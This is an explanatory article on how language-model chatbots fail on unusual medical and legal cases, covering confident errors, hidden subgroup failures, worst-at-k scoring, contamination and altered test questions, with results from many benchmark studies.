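# Language models in clinical history-taking, therapy and legal advice: unusual cases and confident error

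## What these systems do and how they fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model set up for conversation. The big chatbots are general-purpose products, but people ask them about symptoms and disputes with landlords, and developers have built the same kind of model into tools for clinics and law firms. Many of these systems do well on average but fail on unusual cases, and the wording of a wrong answer often gives no sign that it is wrong. This makes it hard to judge whether a given system is fit for use with patients or clients.

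### The settings, and how many people use chatbots in them

Symptom advice is the most familiar use. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections, tells ChatGPT how she is feeling instead of calling her doctor, according to an Associated Press story on PBS (2026). In history-taking, the chatbot asks the questions. Graham, Auger and colleagues, in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, imagine a chatbot interviewing a patient on a long waiting list without rushing, so that the specialist starts with a summary and can order tests in advance. When they wrote, no language-model product had regulatory approval to take a patient's history and make a diagnosis.

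Estimates of how many people use AI for health depend on how the pollster asks. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 20% use them for medical advice. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, asked about the past year and found 32% for physical and mental health combined. Its later poll, from May, found 29% using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before (KFF, 2026). The Gallup poll behind the Associated Press story found about a quarter in the past 30 days. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the company's own survey, three in five adults over three months. The independent polls are close enough to each other that a fifth to a third of American adults is the safer estimate. None of these polls counts people who see an AI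 summary at the top of a search page without asking for one.

According to OpenAI's traffic figures, one in four of its more than 800 million regular users sends a healthcare prompt in a given week, and over 40 million people do so on a given day. These figures include prompts about comparing insurance plans, so they don't show how many people ask about symptoms. But the company is moving further into personal advice. Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

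A therapeutic conversation may not include a question to answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample in which a user says they prefer talking to AI over talking to real people. The reply thanks the user, explains that the chatbot should add to human company and not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. OpenAI chose the sample to show the behaviour it wants, so it is not evidence of what the average reply is like. KFF found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used AI for their mental health in the past year. The share was 30% among the uninsured and 14% among the insured. Nine per cent of adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion.

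Language models also provide crisis support to people who may be in danger. In another of OpenAI's samples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are hovering over the house and stealing thoughts. The reply states that no aircraft can do that, offers a calming exercise, and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or 988, the US crisis line. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people a week on a base of 800 million. The company warns that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare, and that the estimate may change.

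Lawyers use these systems for legal research. In a typical request, a lawyer might ask for appeal decisions on whether a landlord who accepts late rent can still evict, and the system replies with a list of cases and a sentence on each. Penton (2026) reports in *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* that 70 per cent of attorneys at US law firms now use AI at work at least weekly.

Members of the public ask chatbots for legal advice on their own behalf. One person asked for a script to use on the phone after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a property they had left months earlier. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a study by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE and university researchers, includes this example. They surveyed 3,287 people around the start of 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a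 chatbot for help with it. The researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the replies.

### Who acts on the output

These settings differ in subject, but for judging risk it matters more who acts on what the system produces, and on that basis there are four roles:

1. General information: the output explains a topic, and nobody is about to act on it in a particular case.
2. Intake for a professional: the system collects facts, and a clinician or lawyer takes over from there.
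3. A draft that a professional checks: the system proposes a diagnosis, a letter or a list of authorities, and a qualified person approves or corrects it.
4. Advice on which the user acts alone.

A chatbot's error can do more harm when a competent person is less likely to catch it in time. Suppose a city gives tenants five days to answer an eviction notice, but a chatbot's output gives the deadline as thirty. In an overview for a student, the mistake does little harm. In an intake summary for a legal-aid office, it may cause the file to be sorted incorrectly, but the adviser will still want to see the notice itself. In a finished letter, the lawyer should check the number but may only skim. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a danger with text that looks complete. A tenant acting alone waits three weeks and loses the case by default.

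The order is a rule of thumb. A bad intake interview can be worse than a bad draft, because a lawyer can check a draft against the law, but the interview summary doesn't show which questions the system failed to ask.

Errors are also likely to be more common when the user has no professional help. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that a lawyer puts the facts in order before writing a prompt. People without a lawyer leave out facts that matter, bury others in a long story, and include mistaken ideas about the law, which the model may accept and build on. They argue that the users whose prompts are most likely to produce errors are also the least able to notice them.

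People may use a product for advice even if the company offers it as general information. In a KFF survey, 16% of US adults said they had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care. Of those who had used it for physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor, but only 42% of those who had used it for mental health saw a professional. Some of the others surely didn't need a doctor, but a good deal of this information still ends up as advice that users act on alone. Legal users look more cautious. JUSTICE found that only 6% relied on the chatbot alone, though as a group they were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

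Graham and colleagues describe a similar scale for medicine. A clinician "in the loop" approves each output, one "on the loop" supervises a system that does some tasks on its own within set limits, and one "off the loop" leaves the system to run by itself. They expect systems to move from one level to the next only when evidence supports it, but consumer chatbots have in effect started at the "off the loop" level.

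### What makes a case unusual

A case is unusual if it is rare, presents atypically, has missing or contradictory key facts, or falls under a little-documented rule or jurisdiction. Distinguishing these types helps because they call for different remedies.

A rare case involves an uncommon condition or legal situation, so the system needs knowledge that seldom comes up. For example, food protein-induced enterocolitis syndrome, a food allergy that inflames the gut some time after a meal, is easy to mistake for a stomach bug.

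In an atypical presentation, the condition may be common but its signs are unexpected, such as a heart attack that causes nausea and an aching jaw but no chest pain. More knowledge of heart attacks may not help if the system treats the missing chest pain as reassuring. It has to keep considering the dangerous explanation for longer. A similar problem occurs in crisis support when a person never writes an alarming sentence and the danger shows only across many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates aimed at such conversations.

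Cases with missing or contradictory facts have no reliable answer until those facts are clarified, usually by asking a question. For example, a patient may report taking no medicines and ten lines later mention a blood thinner, or a tenant may never give the date on the notice. Such cases are unusual mainly in tests. Lou and Shin cite a report that 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings had no lawyer in 2013, and incomplete accounts are normal from people without one.

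Some legal rules are little documented, such as a small city's rent ordinance or a provision that changed last month. The system has to find the text of such a rule through retrieval (a search that supplies documents to the model) or refer the case to someone who knows the rule, because asking the user more questions will not produce it.

One case can belong to several of these kinds. A tester who labels them all "hard" will find out that a system fails but not what to fix.

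### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high certainty, stated or implied, so the user has no cue to check it. The certainty is usually implied, by an exact number, a case name with a page reference, or a plain instruction to wait until Monday.

The case of the tenant with five days to respond shows how confident error differs from other failures. "You have thirty days" is a confident error. "It is often thirty days, but some cities allow far less, so ring the court today" is a hedged mistake. The number is still wrong, but a tenant who follows the advice will reach someone who can correct it. An ordinary mistake comes without a warning, but the tenant can see that something is wrong, as when the reply gives a deadline earlier than the date on the notice. A refusal contains no false statement, but it can still do harm if it doesn't include at least the number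 of an advice line, because the tenant has lost an evening and is no better off.

A confident error is still confident when a standard disclaimer follows it. If every reply ends with a reminder to consult a professional, the reminder does not help users tell which answers need checking.

Whether an error counts as confident can depend on the reader. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by doctors at the New York medical school. In one asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health listed early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but then advised waiting. A nurse checking a draft would probably notice the contradiction, but a patient who does not know what those signs mean has only the advice to go on. Experience with chatbots does not obviously protect against this. A KFF poll found that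 69% of adults who use AI for health at least monthly feel confident that they can tell true from false in what it produces, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never, but the poll did not test whether they can.

### Why the wording does not track the knowledge

A human expert who is out of their depth often slows down or starts to hedge. A language model's prose need not change in this way because of how the model produces it. In pre-training, as Graham and colleagues explain, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and the process adjusts billions of internal numbers according to how well each prediction matched. Further training on example answers and human ratings then gives it the manner of a helpful assistant. When someone uses the model, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one,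 and the cycle repeats.

Grammar and tone come from practically all of that text, so the model has had vast practice at them. A particular fact may come from a handful of pages. Take the tenant again, with invented numbers. The training text contains a thousand passages on how long tenants have to respond; 950 give thirty days, and three concern this tenant's city, where the answer is five. The city's name in the question should shift the prediction towards "five", but three passages may not shift it far. The model might end up with 60% on "thirty" and 25% on "five". The software picks "thirty", and the sentence reads exactly as it would have read at 99%. The user sees the word and not the percentage. (A real model does not count passages like this, but the pull towards the frequent pattern is of this sort.)

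Favouring the common answer is often sensible. If a set of symptoms has a harmless cause in 99 people out of 100, "probably harmless" is the best single guess, and doctors guess that way too. A careful doctor also asks the question that would identify the hundredth patient, and explains which change in symptoms would mean the patient should come back. A system that favours the common answer but skips both steps is dangerous, especially when the uncommon cause can be fatal.

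However, a very rare disease can still be well covered in the training text, because medical journals publish cases for being unusual. Graham and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison on diagnostic challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, scored 88.7% and the journal's readers 51.4%. The pull should be strongest where the training text has little coverage, but outsiders can seldom tell where that is, since the leading companies often do not disclose what they trained on.

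Developers can train a model to hedge, and models have become better at attaching meaningful confidence scores to their answers in medical tests, though Graham and colleagues still find important limits in that skill. Some training and grading methods reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Because hedging is a learned form of words, only measurement can show whether a model hedges when its answers are wrong.

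### What each kind of study can show

An exam question gives the model all the facts, often with a list of possible answers, so it tests whether the model can reach the right answer after someone else has organized the information. Even that result can be unreliable. Graham and colleagues report that reordering the options, or adding one for "I don't know", can change a model's score significantly. Lou and Shin argue that scores on legal benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, are an upper bound on what a person without a lawyer will get, because lawyers prepare the questions. When they rewrote a sample of questions from one benchmark to resemble lay people's prompts, all three models they tried did worse. The experiment was small and used multiple-choice questions, so it is better evidence that lay prompts lower performance than of how much they lower it.

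A vignette is a short written case, usually with no answer options, that lets the tester change one detail and hold the rest fixed. The Mount Sinai team wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, had three physicians set the right level of urgency for each, and ran every case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies well but under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, advising less urgent care than they required. The 960 interactions allow comparisons between conditions, but they cover only 60 clinical situations. They also don't show what a worried person would have typed, or whether that person would have followed the advice.

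In a simulated-patient study, an actor or a second program plays the patient and reveals facts only when the system asks for them. Unlike an exam or a vignette, this tests the system's interviewing. Google's AMIE, a research system for diagnostic dialogue, outperformed human clinicians on a wide range of measures in a large 2025 set of simulated consultations. The simulated patient follows a script, though, while real patients forget things and digress.

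A randomised trial randomly assigns real people to use the system or do something else, then compares what happens to them. It is the strongest way to show that the system caused a difference in what people decided or how they fared, but it can miss rare harms. If a system causes one missed emergency per thousand users, there is roughly a three in four chance that a trial with 300 people in the chatbot group will include none.

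Observation in live use covers the real mixture of people and problems, including unusual cases that no tester thought of. It can also estimate how common a problem is, which a test set built from hard cases cannot. For example, OpenAI's automated grading scored a GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with the behaviour the company wanted on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI is explicit that the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary traffic. But even a highly accurate detector for something very rare may flag more harmless live conversations than dangerous ones. Outsiders who ask users for their chats see only the ones users agree to share; when JUSTICE asked, 77 of its 233 chatbot users agreed. Logs also rarely record whether the person went to hospital or turned up in court, so an operator who wants to know the outcome has to follow users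 up separately.

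## Building a test in which unusual cases count

Suppose a developer tests a symptom checker on 1,000 cases, 950 of them ordinary and 50 unusual, and later runs a new version on the same cases. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Cases | Old version, right answers | New version, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 912 (96%) | 931 (98%) |
| 50 unusual | 20 (40%) | 15 (30%) |
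| All 1,000 | 932 (93.2%) | 946 (94.6%) |

Someone who reads only the bottom row will approve the new version, although it gets seven in ten unusual cases wrong. Ordinary cases outnumber unusual ones by 19 to 1, so a two-point gain on ordinary cases outweighs a ten-point loss on unusual ones. This is hidden subgroup failure, a high error rate in a group of cases too small to move the average much.

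Nazzal (2026) reports a real example in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. Nazzal gave gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, 45 vignettes, each in three wordings, about patients whose cognitive problems could come from probable Alzheimer-type disease or from depression. In the 108 trials that had a right answer, accuracy was 93.5%, and all seven errors came in cases with moderately strong evidence for Alzheimer's. When such a case also contained conflicting signs of depression, accuracy fell to 44.4%, while the model's average stated confidence was 72.8%. That group has only nine trials, too few to estimate the accuracy precisely, but the errors were clearly not spread evenly.

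### Scoring each case group separately

A team should write down its case groups before it runs the test. It can start with the kinds of unusual case described earlier (rare conditions, atypical presentations, missing or contradictory facts, little-documented rules) and add others from the setting, such as pregnant patients or tenants in one state. A team that picks the groups after seeing the results can unintentionally choose the ones that make the system look good. It may also mistake bad luck for a real weakness, since among twenty small groups one is likely to look bad by chance.

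Results for each group also matter when choosing a product. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test in which models carry out clinical tasks in electronic health records, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 46.3% of the tasks overall, but nearly 60% in endocrinology and 29.2% in nephrology and urology. A kidney clinic that relied on the overall figure would expect better performance than the test found in its field.

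Next, the team should oversample the unusual groups, that is, include far more of their cases than live use would supply. In the invented test, the fall from 40% to 30% is a net loss of five right answers. Even if the new version lost five cases and gained none, chance alone would send all five changes the same way one time in sixteen. With 500 unusual cases the same fall would be a net loss of 50, and luck would be a poor explanation. The raw total from such a test no longer describes ordinary use, but the team can recover that figure by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of real traffic: 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 40% is 93.2% again. (The shares are themselves estimates, and the share of unusual cases is usually the shakiest of them.)

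Some errors also do more harm than others. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,069 open-ended clinical questions, each with a weight *w* from 1 to 5 according to clinical risk. The total score is Σ*ws* / Σ*w*, where *s* is the score on each question, so a question of weight 5 counts five times as much as one of weight 1. On average, the six models tested scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. The ranking needs an independent check because the top model, MedGPT, belongs to the company that employs several of the researchers. The 13.3% drop depends less on MedGPT's result because it is an average over all six models.

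In the invented test, weighting each unusual case 5 and each ordinary case 1 gives the old version 84.3% and the new version 83.8%, which reverses the verdict. Any weight below 3.8 for unusual cases would leave the new version ahead. People who know how the errors affect patients or clients therefore need to set the weights before the results come in. Rarity is also only a rough proxy for harm. A missed heart attack should carry a heavy weight however typical the symptoms, and sending someone to hospital needlessly should usually carry a lighter weight than wrongly keeping them at home.

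A weighted total is still an average, so a test report should also give the worst group's score and the number of cases in that group. The lowest score among many small groups will tend to understate how well the system does on that group, because bad luck helps to put a group at the bottom. That group is worth testing again on new cases.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, shows how much the choice of cases matters. It grades each reply against criteria written by physicians. A vendor could truthfully quote any of the three scores that an OpenAI chart gives for the company's 2025 model o3: 59.8% on the whole set, 92.8% on the subset with criteria that at least two physicians validated, and 31.6% on the conversations chosen for difficulty.

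### The worst of several answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. A tester who asks once may get a good answer and miss a bad one that another user receives.

HealthBench has a score for this, called worst-at-k. The tester collects several answers to each conversation, grades them, and calculates the average lowest grade among *k* answers drawn at random from them. Worst-at-k is the mean of these results over all the conversations. When *k* is 1 it equals the ordinary average, and it can only stay level or fall as *k* grows. For example, if one conversation has ten answers, nine graded 1.0 and one graded 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.92. A draw of five answers includes the bad one half the time, so worst-at-5 is 0.6. A draw of ten always includes it, so worst-at-10 is 0.2.

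The score distinguishes between two situations that can have the same average. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) points out that an average of 0.5 can mean that a model always gets the same half of the questions right, or that it gets every question right half the time. With five answers to each question, the score is 0.5 in the first situation and about 0.03 in the second. A clinic may be able to use a system that is always wrong about the same things, if it can find out what they are and keep the system away from them, but it can do little with a system that might fail on any question.

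*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, puts worst-case performance on HealthBench a third below the average. Wang and colleagues took ten answers to each of 60 questions. At *k* = 10, the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had fallen by two thirds, and even MedGPT's had fallen by about a third. GPT-5.5, which is newer than those 2025 models, solved 46.3% of the *PhysicianBench* tasks at one attempt but succeeded on all three runs for fewer than a third of them. Repeating prompts can also change which model looks best. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models that seemed about equally safe on a single answer differed more and changed rank once the researchers repeated the prompts.

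On *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases built to keep its questions out of training data, o3 scored 35.7%, 35.2% and 35.9% in three runs. These steady totals are good evidence that luck does not drive the comparison between models, but they don't show whether o3 solved the same cases each time.

*CARM* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, warns against reading a worst-at-*k* score as robustness to altered or unfamiliar problems. A model that gives the same wrong advice about an atypical heart attack ten times out of ten is consistent, so the team needs repeated answers within the unusual groups.

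### How many cases a claim of safety needs

Suppose a system handles 300 emergencies without a failure. Its true failure rate might still be 1%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly.

If none of *n* independent cases produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the team therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 4,700 cases.

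The rule is useful for checking reported error rates of zero. In one chart, OpenAI reports that the thinking version of GPT-5 had an error rate of 0.0% for failing to adjust to global health contexts in a part of HealthBench, against 6.2% for o3. No errors in 100 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, and no errors in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%. A perfect score on the 50 unusual cases in the invented test would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

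The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the team cares about. Three thousand rewordings of 60 vignettes are worth much closer to 60 cases than to 3,000. Repeated answers to one prompt don't add cases either. They tell the team about that prompt, and slowly: as *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes, a prompt with no failures in a few samples can still have a real chance of failing. After ten clean answers the upper bound for that one prompt is still about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30%, as it is rough for small numbers.)

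The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. This matters because many large tests use a language model as the grader. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the six models under test. Its agreement with a panel of cancer specialists (0.601 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was close to the specialists' agreement with one another (0.625). This suggests that the model grades about as reliably as a specialist, but neither figure is high, which leaves some doubt about the grades.

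For many rare conditions, nobody has 3,000 cases or ever will. The team can claim only the bound that its cases support, and it can limit the system's role to match.

### Making unusual cases from ordinary ones

Writing unusual cases from scratch takes a lot of expert time, so researchers often alter ordinary ones. The original also serves as a control, because if a model solves it but fails the altered copy, the change is the likely cause.

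One method replaces the right option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the others". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. A clinician then checked every altered question, and only 68 survived as questions whose correct answer really was "none of the other answers". All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68:

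| Model | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasoned would score the same on both versions. That seems too strong, because even for people, recognising a right answer is easier than being sure that every remaining option is wrong. But a fall of 38 points is hard to explain by this difference alone, and the experiment gives good reason to distrust the original scores.

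Anyone who copies the method should also add "none of the above" to questions where it is wrong, because otherwise a model that defaults to it on hard questions will score well. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, added the option to all 70 of their diagnostic cases, and it was correct in 18.

The exact wording of the new option matters too. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in 500 exam questions with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it in 19.2% of the questions and the older GPT-4o in 38.2%. The lower rate doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse, because each question still contains all its facts, and a model that can work out the right answer can reasonably reject the claim that nobody could determine it. GPT-5 also made fewer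 confident errors, giving a wrong answer with stated confidence above 80% in 18.6% of the questions, against 42.8% for GPT-4o.

Another method is to include a familiar but misleading cue. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written this way. They target what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, in which a habitual solution blocks a better one. In one question, a patient on blood thinners has symptoms that suggest a bleed in the brain, but was born without a brain. Others give a laboratory value just past a familiar treatment threshold, along with a reason the threshold does not apply. In a question about taking blood pressure from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

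Five physicians averaged 66% on mARC-QA. The best models scored 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1), and most of the others scored below 50%. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its answers. By that measure, even the best models were overconfident.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built a similar trap on a much larger scale, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the story but changes the key evidence so that a competing diagnosis becomes the right one. GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the unaltered cases, but in 51.9% of those pairs it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. This trap rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 got both cases right in only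 15.8% of all pairs. The researchers had deliberately started from cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, which helps to explain the poor scores on the unaltered cases. The trap rates would therefore probably be lower in a normal mix of patients.

A tester can also remove a decisive fact. Delete the kidney disease from a question about painkillers, or the date from an eviction notice, and the right response is to ask for it. Here an expert has to confirm that the fact really is decisive, since otherwise the original answer may still stand. In mARC-QA, 53 of the 100 questions include the option of seeking more clinical data. In one of them the patient seems to be unconscious, and the sensible first step, which GPT-4o missed, is to try to wake the patient up. Models do better when the prompt raises the subject. Nazzal required gpt-4.1-nano to state in every trial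 whether it needed more information, and in the 45 trials with missing facts its verdict was always right. That is some comfort for a developer who can write the prompt, but a member of the public will seldom think to add the question. (In law, researchers have removed the correct holding from the choices, which tests much the same ability.)

The last method puts a false premise in the question, such as "Since antibiotics cure flu, how many days of amoxicillin should my son take?" or "As every tenant has thirty days to answer, can I leave this until after my holiday?" A good reply corrects the premise first. A reply that avoids the premise without correcting it leaves the user with the mistaken belief, so the scoring should treat it separately from both a correction and an answer that builds on the error. The control is the same question with a true premise, because otherwise a model that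 disputes every premise would get full marks. This test matters most for systems that the public uses directly because, as Lou and Shin point out, people without a lawyer bring mistaken ideas about the law to the chatbot.

### Are altered questions too artificial?

No doctor will meet a conscious patient without a brain, and Kim and colleagues concede that the cases in their questions are unlikely to occur in practice. A critic can add that strange questions invite misreading, because examinees reasonably assume that an exam question describes a normal world. A model that assumes the same is following a convention. There is a related dispute about triage tests that force the model to choose from fixed answers.

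The objection is right about rates. A model that fails half of mARC-QA will not fail half of its patients, so the score is not an estimate of harm. But the experiments are evidence about how a model fails, and that matters in ordinary medicine. A model could make the same mistake with a patient on blood thinners whose headache has another cause, and there the evidence against the wrong answer would be less decisive than in the test question.

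Test builders can also check whether a question is merely unfair. Kim and colleagues looked at the 20 questions that most of their physicians got wrong, reasoning that models would answer them inconsistently if they were ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. This is at best suggestive evidence that the questions were fair, since a model can also be consistently wrong about a badly written question. Chen and colleagues had four physicians review 1,500 of their pairs for plausibility, among other things, and 96.1% passed. Bedi and colleagues' experience is the better guide for anyone planning to alter questions by machine. They had to discard 32 of 100 altered questions, which would have stayed in the test with wrong answer keys if the clinician had not checked them.

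### Newer models and real rare cases

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and some of the results hold up less well than others. Sensitivity to the order of the options seems to have faded. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four models on the same 100 MedQA questions, first with the options in their original order and then with them shuffled. Shuffling had no detectable effect on three of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.5 scored four points higher after it.

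It is harder to tell whether the "none of the others" result still holds. In March 2026, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) still listed the substitution as future work. There are signs of progress outside medicine. *DialToM* (2026), which tests whether models can predict where a conversation will go, includes items on which "none of the above" is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it on 53% to 76% of those items, depending on the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 93% to 99%, and chose it wrongly at most 4% of the time. Some of that improvement probably carries over to medical questions, but this still needs to be tested. mARC-QA also needs a rerun, since there seem to be no published results for 2026 models. The closest available test is *MedEinst*, which used models from 2025.

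RheumBench tests the diagnosis of real rare diseases with 70 cases. Sixty come from published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and the important alternatives to them, and 10 come from a hospital in Hamburg. In the original test, ten systems named the diagnosis in free text, and the best put the right one first in 57.1% of the cases. In October 2026, Madrid-García and colleagues gave newer models the same cases with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had answered 171 of 172 rheumatology exam questions correctly (99.4%), but it chose the right diagnosis in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 97.7% on the exam questions and 63.5% on the cases.

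Some of the drop comes from the format, since the exam questions had only four or five options. But 76.9% also makes the system look better than it should, because it covers only the 52 cases in which the right diagnosis was among the candidates, which were taken from the earlier systems' own answers. It excludes the other 18 cases, where the right diagnosis was missing. With so few cases, the margin of error is also wide, from about 64% to 86%. Still, a current model that is nearly perfect on the exam missed roughly one in four of these rare cases, which is the pattern shown in the invented table.

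Models do not always score lower on rare diseases. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all six models scored higher on early detection of rare diseases than on diagnosis of common conditions (0.81 against 0.76 for o3, for example). The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, and a question that lists the textbook signs of a rare disease may make the answer obvious. A team that builds a rare-disease group should therefore include patients who present early or with only half the signs, as well as patients with the full textbook signs.

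### When the model has seen the test

Contamination means that test questions, perhaps with their answers, were in the model's training text. This is hard to avoid because medical exam questions are all over the web. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 test questions and can work out 80% of the rest. It will score 86% on the test but only 80% on new questions. The extra six points come from memorised answers, which don't help with new patients in a clinic because their cases were not in the training text.

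Contamination also makes the gap between ordinary and unusual cases look wider, because the model has already seen the original questions but not the altered ones. This may explain part of the drop that Bedi and colleagues measured, since memorising the right answer doesn't help a model when that answer has been removed from the options.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tests directly for memorisation. The researchers gave twelve current models only the four answer choices of a medical question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models recovered about 25% of the questions, which is a lot to recover from the answers alone. Models that reconstructed more also scored higher on the ordinary test, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a better model may be better at both tasks for other reasons.

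Answer choices can also help a model that has memorised nothing. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 got 37.7% right on a test that includes images when it was given only the text. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The original wrong options had apparently given clues to the answer. The practical remedy is to withhold the choices, since a patient wouldn't supply them either. When *From Small to Large* did so, the gap between large models and their smaller counterparts grew from 10.1 points to 13.4. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a small model that it can run on its own computers.

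The surest protection against memorisation is to write new cases, keep them off the web, and replace them from time to time. A simpler check is to compare results on old and recent questions. Madrid-García and colleagues added 30 questions from the latest three years of the Spanish specialty exam to their older set. Three of the models they compared, including GPT-6 Luna, scored within four points of their results on the old questions, and a fourth, Microsoft-Decision-1, scored three to nine points lower. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of Luna's 97.7%, although 30 questions may be too few to detect a modest effect, and even recent exams may be in the training data of a model released in 2026.

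## Testing medical history-taking, diagnosis and advice on urgency

In a consultation, unlike an exam, a model has to collect the facts itself. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's questions bring out the decisive fact in 80% of cases. It makes the right diagnosis 90% of the time with that fact and never without it. Its accuracy would be 90% on an exam that supplies all the facts, but only 72% in consultations. CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues published in 2025, measured this kind of loss in models of the GPT-4 generation. A simulated patient revealed the facts of an exam case only in reply to questions, and the models diagnosed less accurately than when they were given the full written case. Systems designed for consultations have performed much better, at least in tests with actors playing patients.

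### Consultations with actors

The best-known result comes from *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, in which Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared Google's AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios. In each one, they consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

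After each consultation, AMIE and the physicians also submitted a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. AMIE's list was more likely to include the right condition, whether the specialists counted only the first entry or all ten. Counting all ten favours AMIE, because it always listed ten conditions and the physicians listed about five on average, so the first entry is a fairer test. The physicians were also not used to consulting by text chat. AMIE's advantage was statistically clear at every list length only in respiratory and internal medicine. AMIE did worse than the physicians in the 15 scenarios from obstetrics, gynaecology and urology, though with so few cases this could be chance.

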